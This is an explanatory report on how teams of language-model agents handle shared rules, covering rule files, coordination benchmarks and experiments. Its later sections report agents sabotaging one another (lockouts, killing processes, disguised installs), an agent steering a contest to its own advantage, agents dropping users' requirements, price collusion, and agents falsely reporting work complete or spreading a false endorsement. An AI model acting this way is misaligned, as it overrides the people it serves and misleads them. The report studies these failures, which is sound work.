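# How teams of language-model agents contradict, renegotiate and overwrite their shared rules

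## How a team of agents is given its rules

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools. Besides answering questions, it can open files, run programs, send messages and move appointments. By 2026 people had several such agents working on the same code, documents and calendars, and agents that share work need shared rules about how to do it. A shared rule is any norm that several agents are meant to follow, and it is nearly always an ordinary sentence that each agent reads and applies for itself. The agents may interpret the sentence differently, negotiate it away among themselves, or edit the text that contains it.

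### Agents, harnesses and contexts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through one of its tools, and observes the outcome, which it uses to make its next plan.

The model itself produces only text. Ordinary software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. If the model's output asks for a file, the harness opens the file and puts the contents where the model can see them; if the output asks to delete a database, the harness can refuse. (Reid and colleagues keep a separate word, scaffold, for the software that gives access to tools. Most people fold the two together and say harness for both.)

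A model's context is everything it can see when it decides what to do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, says the context includes the conversation so far, the files and command outputs the agent has looked at, saved notes, and standing instructions. When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. This can drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and any rules lost this way no longer affect what the agent does.

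For that reason, people put lasting rules in a rule file, which the harness loads into the context at the start of each session.

### Three agents and one rule file

Suppose three coding agents share a repository, the folder that holds a program's code and the history of its changes. The interface agent builds the web pages, the reports agent writes summaries for customers, and the release agent prepares each new version for publication. Their rule file contains two rules. The first requires all dates to be stored in UTC, the world's reference time, because mixed time zones put records hours out of order. The second allows only the release agent to change the database schema, the layout of tables and columns, because two agents who rearrange the same tables at about the same time will break each other's code.

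How those two lines reach the agents depends on the product. In Claude Code, the file is called CLAUDE.md. The harness collects every CLAUDE.md from the folder where the agent starts and all the folders above it, and joins them into one text with the broadest first. It loads files in subfolders only when the agent accesses something there. The model receives the joined text as a user message. Anthropic describes this text in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two of the files conflict, the model may follow either one.

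Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for a file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a chain that the harness builds once per run, from a personal file down through the repository to the current folder, with at most one file per folder and a default limit of 32 KiB in total. OpenAI promises more than Anthropic does about conflicts, since the closer file is supposed to override the broader one. But the mechanism is only that the closer file comes later in the text. The broader rule is still there for the model to read. (A file named AGENTS.override.md does displace the AGENTS.md beside it.)

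Two agents in one repository can start with different rules. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it, and Codex ignores any file name that is not on its list. If a repository has both files, the two products' agents therefore read different rules unless someone links the files. A CLAUDE.local.md, which holds one developer's private notes, also counts as a CLAUDE.md for this check. If the UTC line is in AGENTS.md and the developer who runs the reports agent adds a CLAUDE.local.md, that agent stops reading the line.

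Agents also reload their rules at different times. Codex keeps the instructions it loaded at the start until someone restarts it, while Claude Code rereads the main instruction file after each compaction, so an edit made while a team is running may reach one agent but not another.

### How a team is put together

In the simplest team, a coordinator agent receives every request, divides the work and hands the pieces to helper agents. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a large version at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, where planner agents split a goal into parts and delegate them to worker agents. No agent both plans and writes code, which keeps each context small but gives each worker only a narrow view of what the others are doing.

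Agents can also work as peers who write to each other directly and pick tasks from a common list. Claude Code's agent teams combine this with a coordinator. The session the user talks to, which Anthropic calls the lead, creates the tasks, and the teammates claim them and exchange messages without going through the lead. Anthropic explains that each teammate loads the rule file itself but does not receive the lead's conversation history. If the user tells the lead that nobody should touch the invoices table this week, the other agents won't know unless the lead passes it on.

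In the third arrangement, each agent serves a different user, and the agents interact because their users share something. No agent has seen all the requests, and each may have instructions that the others haven't seen.

All three arrangements were on sale in some form by the end of 2026. Claude Code offers agent teams as an experimental feature. Cursor's Projects began in September with one coordinator for one engineer. Since November, each member of a human team has been able to direct their own agent, which has workers under it, and the members' agents communicate with each other (Khandelwal, *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*). OpenAI's dots are personal assistants that each work across one user's apps. The company extended them to Plus subscribers on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

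How common such teams are depends on the field. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) describe a rapid move from research prototypes to mass-market products, and their leading example is a coding tool. Reid and colleagues, who consulted practitioners from Australian and other firms in mid-2026, found deliberate coordination between agents rare outside coding. Elsewhere, they saw different people's agents run into each other in shared documents and calendars, which can happen without anyone designing a team.

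### Four kinds of shared rule

An instruction comes from a user or from an operator, the person or company that sets the agent up. Both lines in the example are instructions. An instruction can be in a rule file, in the system prompt (the operator's opening text) or in a chat message. The chat message is the least reliable of the three, because compaction can remove it and teammates never receive it.

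An agreement is a rule that agents settle among themselves by message. In a case from Khandelwal that is close to the example, one person's feature reads from a database whose schema a teammate is changing, and the two agents agree in advance on the order of work. An agreement exists only in the messages, and so in the contexts of the agents that exchanged them. A third agent cannot know about it unless somebody writes it down in a shared place. Cursor's swarm had to solve this problem because planners unaware of each other were building the same thing in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the agents there record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document.

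Agreements also carry less authority than instructions, at least where the harness tracks who sent each message. Claude Code labels a teammate's message as coming from another session, not the user, and a teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf.

A convention is an unwritten pattern that agents follow because the others do. An agent picks it up from the existing code and from whatever record of past behaviour it happens to read. If every table in the repository has a singular name, an agent adding a new table will probably give it a singular name too. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which groups of language-model agents arrived at shared names for things without central direction.

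An enacted rule is a written rule that agents or people adopt by a set procedure, such as a vote. It is kept in a document that the procedure governs. In experiments, this is often a list of rules in every agent's context, which researchers call a constitution. If the three agents vote two to one to require a day's notice for every schema change, and the rule is added to the list, it binds even the agent that voted against it, which an agreement could not do.

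A rule can change from one kind to another, and there may be no record of the change. If two agents agree on a rule and one of them adds it to CLAUDE.md, the next agent to start will receive it inside a user message, in the same form as everything the owner wrote. Who can edit such files varies a good deal, but agents do edit them as part of normal work. For example, OpenAI's *Customization* suggests that developers ask Codex, in a comment on proposed code, to add a point to AGENTS.md.

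### From formal norms to sentences

Computer scientists studied rules for groups of software agents long before language models, and wrote them in logic. Bădică and colleagues give the example O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, where O marks an obligation; P and F would mark a permission and a prohibition. Either a monitor program fined or excluded agents that broke the rules, or the agents punished each other. A designer could prove that certain bad states, such as gridlock, would never occur if all the agents followed the rules.

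*Practical Reasoning with Norms* shows how exact this could be. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines a norm as a list of five items, ⟨d_o, a_con, a_sub, dl, c⟩. The first marks an obligation or a prohibition, a_con is the action that brings the norm into force, a_sub is the action it requires or forbids, dl is a deadline, and c is a cost. For the reports agent, the schema rule might come out as

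⟨prohibition, join_project, alter_schema, project_end, 10⟩

A program tests for a violation by searching the record of actions for alter_schema between the day the agent joined and the day the project ends. If it finds that action, the agent has broken the rule.

The sentence in the rule file has no such test behind it. It doesn't specify whether adding an index, which speeds up searches but leaves every column alone, counts as changing the schema, or whether writing a script for the release agent to change it later does. Each agent has to decide from its own copy of the text and whatever else is in its context. It decides again at every step of the loop, because the harness passes the context back to the model each time and the model works out the next action afresh. The interface agent could treat adding an index as harmless in the morning and forbidden in the afternoon. Bădică and colleagues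 note that the same prompt may produce different responses, and that it is practically impossible to know what a model takes a word like "harm" or "privacy" to mean.

The older approach had limited reach because somebody had to translate every norm into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives this burden as a reason to use language models, which can take norms in natural language. For example, a rule file can include "Be considerate towards the people who will maintain this code", which would be hopeless to write as a formula.

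Formal checks still exist. OpenAI advises developers to pair AGENTS.md with programs that catch violations automatically, and a short program could reject any date without a UTC marker. But this again requires someone to encode rules by hand, one at a time, and most lines in a rule file are never encoded this way.

### Contradicting, renegotiating and overwriting

Agents contradict a rule when they act against it, or act on incompatible versions of it, while its text stays unchanged and nobody settles on a replacement. For example, the reports agent might save invoice dates in Sydney time because the customer who asked for the report lives there.

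Agents renegotiate a rule when they agree by message on different terms and follow those instead. For example, the interface agent might need a missing column and ask the release agent for permission to add it, and the two might agree that small additions no longer need to go through the release agent. The file still reserves schema changes for the release agent, and the two lines don't specify whether it can delegate that authority.

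Agents overwrite a rule when they change its text. While tidying the rule file, the reports agent might replace "only the release agent may change the database schema" with "coordinate schema changes with the release agent". Every agent that starts afterwards would then load the weaker rule.

Any of these may be legitimate. A user who changes their mind about time zones and has an agent update the file has properly overwritten a rule. They become a problem when the people who own the rule don't know about them. Checking the rule file will reveal only an overwriting, because the Sydney dates are in the database and the deal about small additions is in two agents' messages. One can also lead to another. Once the database holds a few hundred Sydney dates, the interface agent may find it easier to agree with the reports agent on a time-zone label than to convert them, and the next agent to update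 the rule file may record the label as the rule.

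## Agents that agree on a rule and then follow different versions of it

Agents often contradict a shared rule without disputing it. They agree on a rule by message, then produce work that follows different versions of it. The best measurements come from programming, where tests can show whether two agents' work fits together.

### Agreements that agents do not carry out

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same code, and each has to add one feature. Neither can see the other's assignment or edits, but they can exchange messages at any time. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every set of features and checking that it passed all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, so agents that don't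 coordinate are likely to make incompatible changes. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of that fall would be expected, because the whole team fails if any one feature does. An 83% chance of success per feature would give 69% for two agents, 57% for three and 47% for four, but the measured rates for three and four agents were well below that.

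Pairs of agents that could send messages were no more successful than pairs that couldn't, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages and most models had fewer merge conflicts as a result. Khatua and colleagues think this is because the agents mostly coordinated on who would edit which lines. That does prevent merge conflicts. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent put a plan in its first message and 51.5% otherwise. But two changes can merge cleanly and still be incompatible. One pair divided up the lines correctly and failed because the agents had never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Similarly, the interface agent and the reports agent could agree on who edits the date functions without discussing time zones.

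To find out why coordination broke down, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent had explained what it was doing and the other acted as if that work did not exist. For example, one agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where its code would go. The merge still failed because the first agent worked as if the partner's code would not be there.

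Another 32% were broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines, so that it would run before anything else, and later reported the work complete. The check was missing from the merged code. The agent's partner had relied on the report and could not have tested it, because the two worked on separate copies. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an unanswered direct question about which approach to take.

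These percentages come from a small sample and depend on the readers' judgement, but they suggest that about three quarters of the failures were not caused by a lack of messages. This matters for any rule that exists only as an agreement, because a clear exchange of messages is usually the only evidence that the agents have adopted it.

### Results with newer models

The project behind the benchmark, CooperBench (2026), repeated the comparison in May with GPT-5.5. This time the paired agents could fetch each other's changes through git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The project also tried a more structured pair, in which a lead agent wrote its own feature, then pulled in its partner's work and tested the two together. Both agents shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes.

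| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with git | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% |
| Pair with a lead, task list and scratchpad | 390 of 636 | 61% |

The gap between a plain pair and a single agent had therefore shrunk to five percentage points. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model, because the agents could also see more of each other's work than in January. The gap also depended on the harness. On a 50-task subset, pairs running in OpenAI's Codex did 4 points worse than a single agent, while pairs in a second harness did 14 points worse.

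Git also introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of the plain pairs, both agents submitted the same changes. They had pulled from each other until they shared one version, which contained the solution to one feature but had lost the other.

The project then removed parts of the structured arrangement one at a time. The agents passed 31 of 50 tasks with the full arrangement, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. The drops are large, though the samples are small, and each followed the removal of a text that both agents could read.

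*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for plain pairs. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent passed 26 and a plain pair passed 13, a drop similar to the January penalty. A pair with rules built into its harness passed 28. So whether two agents do worse than one seems to depend a good deal on the harness around the model.

Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If no agent can pass a broken task, the published success rates are all too low by a factor of about 1.4, but the ratio of pairs' success rates to single agents' would be unchanged.

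### Ignored messages and unchecked claims

MAST, a taxonomy from 2025, lists 14 ways in which agent teams fail, including disobeying a role, ignoring another agent's input and losing the conversation history. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied it to failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. The most common errors were ignored input and incorrect verification. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, ignored input was especially common when something other than the agent decided when to consult. Teams that communicate more have more chances to fail in this way, since there are more messages to ignore.

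In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, 94.9% contained a failure to recover from an error, such as an ignored correction. A high percentage is expected here, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.

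Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but the agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. The groups differed mainly in whether the agents corrected their mistakes. Most of the agents ran on small, open-weight models, and none of the debates was about following a rule, so the rates may not carry over to a team of frontier coding agents.

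MAST came out of systems where all the agents work for the same person or organisation. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, dropped that assumption. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different party and had its own documents, credentials and private instructions. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. From these runs the researchers derived 20 failure modes, several of which leave agents with different versions of a rule:

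- An agent that delegates a task drops or loosens a limit on the way, such as a price ceiling or a required approval.
- Two agents settle something in conversation and then file records that disagree. The pairs that avoided this read out the terms to each other before filing.
- An agent acts on an approval that has expired.
- A final record no longer shows which instruction authorised it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, because they did not design the runs to measure rates and relied partly on automatic labelling. One result is still unusually clear: they found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

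This result doesn't fit well with an explanation that Khatua and colleagues suggest for the wrong expectations in their own study, that models have learned to distrust claims they cannot verify and so fail to build on what a partner tells them. If distrust were the whole explanation, agents should check claims when they can, but here they had the chance and didn't. It seems more likely that agents accept a statement and then fail to use it. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw something similar when agents noticed a contradiction and carried on. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so neither can establish what caused the other's results.

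### Situations that look alike

Using a more capable model does not help agents adapt to a change they have not been told about. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents working in parallel would adapt when the interface their code shared changed. Without any signal about the change, two vendors' models and a small model all scored 0.00. With the relevant plan, frontier models scored 1.00 and the small model scored 0.60. The small model's remaining failures came from slips such as stray edits and half-finished changes.

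Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for when this kind of ignorance is fatal. (Heng works for a company, Tote AI.) Let x be a possible situation, C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it, and Ω(x) what the agent observes, which for a language model is its context. A policy π picks an action on the basis of the observation alone. The observation-aliasing theorem states that a policy whose choice is valid in every situation exists if and only if, for every observation y that can occur,

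⋂ { C(x) : Ω(x) = y } ≠ ∅

In words, all the situations that look the same to the agent must have at least one valid action in common.

Suppose such a policy exists. For any observation y, it picks the same action, π(y), in every situation consistent with y, so that action must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if all the situations consistent with each observation share a valid action, the policy can pick one of those shared actions.

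Now take the three agents and their rule that all dates must be in UTC. They have a new invoice to save, and they find that the last two hundred invoices are in Sydney time. There are two possible histories:

- The owner approved Sydney time for invoices in a chat that has since ended, and never updated the rule file.
- The owner approved nothing, and an earlier agent made a mistake.

The rule file and the database look the same under both histories. If the agents have to save the invoice now, they must use Sydney time under the first history and UTC under the second, so no policy is right in both cases. An agent that follows the file will break the owner's current rule under the first history, and an agent that copies the existing invoices will break it under the second.

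Guessing at random helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that k situations look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent's probability of picking any given action is then the same in all k situations, so its probabilities of success across them add up to at most 1. In at least one situation, its probability of success is therefore at most 1/k. In the invoice example, k is 2, so this limit is 1/2.

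Heng shows that the three agents can't tell the two histories apart by talking if none of them has seen anything that distinguishes them. An agent's first message can depend only on its own context. Every later message depends on the sender's context and the messages before it, so by induction the whole conversation depends only on the agents' starting contexts. Those contexts are the same under both histories, so the conversation is too. Randomness doesn't change this, since any given set of random draws produces the same conversation under both histories.

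If the agents may hold the invoice back until the owner replies, the condition holds because waiting is valid under both histories. They could also ask the owner or search an archive of old chats. The answer would be a new observation, and a single yes or no is enough to tell two histories apart.

Talking helps when one of the agents has the missing fact. If the release agent's session is still running and contains the owner's message, that agent only needs to tell the others. The theorem then no longer applies to the team, and a wrong invoice would be a communication failure like those in CooperBench. But if one agent had loaded an old copy of the rule file and another a new one, comparing the copies would show that the rule had changed, and the agents would still need to find out which copy came later.

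In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when agents could look things up. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

### An experiment with a missing event

Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each task is a log of 60 events in which three teams change one shared setting, undo changes and reapply them. The model has to name the version that is current at the end. Heng prepared every task twice, once with the last event visible and once with it blanked out. Without that event, any of three versions could be the current one, so guessing should succeed a third of the time.

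| What the model could use | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that can reveal it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
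| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores between 12 and 17 differs significantly from guessing. This is to be expected, because Heng built the tasks so that the answer could not be found. The log itself was easy, since one sentence was enough to raise every score to 40. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which suggests that it detected that something was missing, but the task did not let it decline to answer.

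In a companion study, Heng ran 80 new tasks on two Anthropic models. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that information, Claude Opus 5.5 got between 13 and 21 right, depending on the set-up, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got between 0 and 6, far below the roughly 27 expected from guessing. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku gave the version that had been current just before the hidden event, as if nothing had changed.

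This is probably the most useful result for anyone who maintains a rule file. An agent that misses an amendment may well go on applying the old rule, with no sign of hesitation. How often agents are in that position is another matter, which Heng's constructed tasks cannot answer. (Heng's other experiments, on shared budgets and undone changes, are about who should enforce a limit.)

Agents' agreements can also conflict when each pair has complete information about its own agreement. Suppose the interface agent and the reports agent agree that web pages and reports will use the same time zone. The reports agent and the release agent agree that reports and archived copies will use the same one. The release agent and the interface agent then agree that archived copies and web pages will use different ones, so that nobody confuses them. The agents can keep any two of these agreements but not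 all three, and no pair will notice the conflict by checking only its own agreement.

Heng found the same pattern when agents matched terms between several vocabularies. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no contradictions in 40 tasks. When a separate agent call handled each pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in 9 of the 40 tasks, and a check on each pair caught none of them.

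### What a summary leaves out

Agents can lose the deciding fact even after they have seen it. The AI Village is a long-running experiment in which agents from different companies share a group chat, email and documents, and work towards goals such as raising money for charity. It began with four agents and had 27 by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each session starts with a prompt that includes the agent's goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. If the file is too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary.

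Kozobarich describes two ways an agent's memory can fail. The agent may forget something and repeat work, which is fairly easy to spot, or it may remember a conclusion without the doubts that went with it. The memory file then contains a note that an issue has been resolved, or that the agent checked a document thoroughly, and the agent treats this as settled in the next session. During a session, agents often catch such mistakes by going back to the log of their actions, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left.

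A rule can change in the same way. Suppose the owner writes that Sydney time might be fine for this customer's invoices, and that she will confirm on Friday. The reports agent notes "Sydney time for invoices, pending confirmation", and a later summary shortens this to "Sydney time for invoices". On Monday, the agent cannot tell whether the owner confirmed, and nothing in its context shows that confirmation was ever pending. In Heng's terms, the summary has merged two situations that call for different actions.

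During a project on global poverty, agents in the Village built a website that checks whether people are eligible for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents misread it as a sign that the tool was useful and, though nobody had told them to mention Heifer, wrote into memory that all future messages to charities should include this endorsement. The instruction stayed in the memory file, and by the end the agents were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

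Other agents can spread an error like this by building on it. In another episode, Village agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed, and later refused to believe the humans who told them it wasn't real. Kozobarich's evidence comes from observation rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often memories go wrong or which models are worst, but it does show whole chains of events that a short benchmark would miss.

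The agents in the Village tried to remedy this by keeping extensive records, including handoff notes, guides for newcomers and documents of lessons learned. But they failed to point new agents to the guides, and rediscovered lessons they had already written down. Even after they gained the ability to search the Village's history, they made little practical use of it.

Agents use shared records in some settings. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a common store without asking them to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 coordinated in all 50 of their runs, and a Google model in none. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 runs at one laboratory and 7 of 28 in a replication. Most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything to the store, but it also mattered whether they checked it again after their partner had written something.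 Agents in the Village wrote a great deal but seldom checked the shared records.

A harness can show agents the record so they don't have to look for it. Du and colleagues replaced a team of agents with new ones that had no memory of earlier work, and gave them a new product to build. Without inherited rules, the new team's software behaved correctly in 25.4% of the tests. This rose to 34.6% when the harness supplied the old team's rules as text, and to 41.2% when the harness also acted on the rules itself.

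## Agents given incompatible instructions

Every task in CooperBench had a joint solution, though many pairs of agents failed to find it. But users can also give agents instructions that have no joint solution. Suppose one manager tells the interface agent to convert the invoices to Sydney time, while another tells the reports agent to convert them to UTC. Even if both agents understand and follow their instructions fully, they will keep undoing each other's work.

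Let Sᵢ be the set of outcomes that would satisfy user i. The instructions are incompatible if

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ = ∅

so that no outcome satisfies everyone. Messages between the agents may reveal that the intersection is empty, but they can't put anything into it. Somebody has to give up part of what they asked for, and either the users or their agents will decide who.

### Three migrations of one backend

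Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with incompatible instructions, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each run, the researchers put three copies of one model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's Python backend. The researchers told one copy to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew about the other two. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, adds that the agents had no ready-made way to communicate. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

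With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out of the server, ran programs that repeatedly stopped the others' programs, and disguised some of what they had installed.

### From undone work to assumed hostility

The Rust agent deploys its new backend and later finds a TypeScript one in its place. Nothing in its context mentions anyone else with a claim on the server, so the cause could be a forgotten script, a colleague with different instructions or an intruder. The Rust agent restores its own version, as its instruction seems to require, and the TypeScript agent then finds that its work has disappeared.

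After two or three rounds of this, each agent has good evidence that somebody is deliberately replacing its work. It is right about that but mistaken about the purpose, since the other agent is trying to build a TypeScript backend, not to harm the Rust one. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* is therefore only half fair in calling the agents paranoid. If the Rust agent writes a program that automatically restores its version, it gives the others the same evidence about itself.

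Something similar can happen without any technical attack. In *Trilemma* (2026), each agent serves a different employee, who may have reasons the agent should keep confidential, such as wanting to avoid a particular colleague. One agent decided that another was prolonging a standoff to make it give in or accept a coin toss. It called this "sabotage-by-stalemate" and confronted the other agent openly. Agents can easily mistake another agent's confidential reason for a hostile plan, because they see only its behaviour.

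An agent can still avoid sabotage when it doesn't know who it is dealing with. In Heng's terms, a colleague with contrary orders and an intruder may produce the same observations, but stopping to ask somebody is a sensible response to both. An agent will miss that option if it treats finishing the task as the only acceptable result. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes roughly this view in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson calls the problem overeagerness and expects harder reinforcement learning to make it worse, so that subtler mistakes could start such conflicts even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

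An agent can understand the situation quite well, recognise the other agents as colleagues, and still talk itself into using force against them. In one transcript that Anthropic quotes, an agent running on Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access, which it described as very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues. It then weighed that harm against an endless cycle of replacements that would leave the server unusable.

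### How the runs ended

Anthropic distinguished four endings. A run ended by force if one agent settled the conflict by locking the others out, and by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never reached a settlement.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to the two models repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

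In these truces, the agents often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 count as truces even though one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. That is better for users than a permanent lockout, but their agents still lost access to the server for a time because another agent decided to lock them out. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may use force sooner.

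Each run also used three copies of the same model. Elsewhere in the same publication, Anthropic reports that copies tend to make the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. A settlement that one copy of Mythos 5 accepts will probably be acceptable to the other two. It is much less clear that Mythos 5 could reach a truce as reliably with agents from other companies.

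### Truces as bargains

Some truces left the choice of language to a person, but in several runs with Mythos 5 the agents made the choice themselves. They proposed a contest in which each would build its version and the best-performing one would stay.

The Rust agent reasoned in advance that Rust would probably win the contest, that the proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled", and that it should avoid appearing to choose a metric because it favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the contest and lost, then handed over the backend and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

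The Rust agent's proposal to use whichever language performed best moved the bargaining from the language to the test. The agents told to use Go and TypeScript had no reason to agree on Rust, but they could agree to a test that sounded neutral. Compilation time might have favoured Go, and the number of a company's programmers who could already read the code might have favoured TypeScript. By proposing its test first, the Rust agent had a good chance of settling the outcome before anyone ran a comparison.

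The contest was arguably a reasonable way to settle the dispute. The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. A performance test measures something people often want from a backend, whereas a lockout rewards whichever agent acts first. The contest also ended the sabotage and left someone with working software.

*The Agents Called a Truce* objects to the truce because the agents gave up something that belonged to their users. It argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents' agreement dropped two of the three users' requirements. The user who wanted Go may have wanted it because her team knows Go, or because the rest of the product is written in it. Nobody asked her, and a performance test can't measure either reason.

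Claude Code's labels on teammates' messages would not have helped much here. Each losing agent gave up its own user's request, so there was no false claim of authority to detect from a label.

I think the second reading better explains who had authority, while the first better describes the damage. The two are easier to reconcile if the agents use the contest only to advise the users, which means they stop fighting, measure all three versions and give the users the results. Once the losing agents hand over the backend, the agents' agreement has replaced the users' instructions, and the users may not find out until they see a Rust program where they expected something else.

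Making agents more willing to compromise has a drawback too. Anderson points out that agents which readily abandon their task for a group's are more likely to collude on a large scale, while agents trained to resist pressure may hold on to their goals too firmly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Talking early helped them avoid a ruinous price war, but customers would have paid more as a result.

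The migration experiment was a severe test because the researchers planted the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights on the server. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The results therefore show how such a conflict can develop and end, but the truce rate doesn't measure how often agents fight in ordinary deployments.

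### Users who compete for a shared resource

Users' requests often conflict only because there isn't enough time, money or computing power for all of them, though each would be easy to satisfy alone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied such conflicts in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios with up to five models: Qwen3.8-Max, the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

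They compared a coordinator, which served every user, with two kinds of team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in a peer-to-peer team could send each other messages, and those in a silent team could not. The researchers normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The scenarios came from four environments:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text by which providers meter a model's work.
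- Programmers share a merge queue, which tests their changes one after another before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent has to move somebody else's routine appointment and then rebook that person.
- Groups of friends or colleagues share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, which their personal assistants arrange.

Peer-to-peer teams did worse than coordinators in all four environments. The results for the two Claude models in the first three were:

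| Environment and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best achievable job value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best achievable release value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For the personal assistants, the researchers measured whether the final order or booking respected one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators respected the request about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams.

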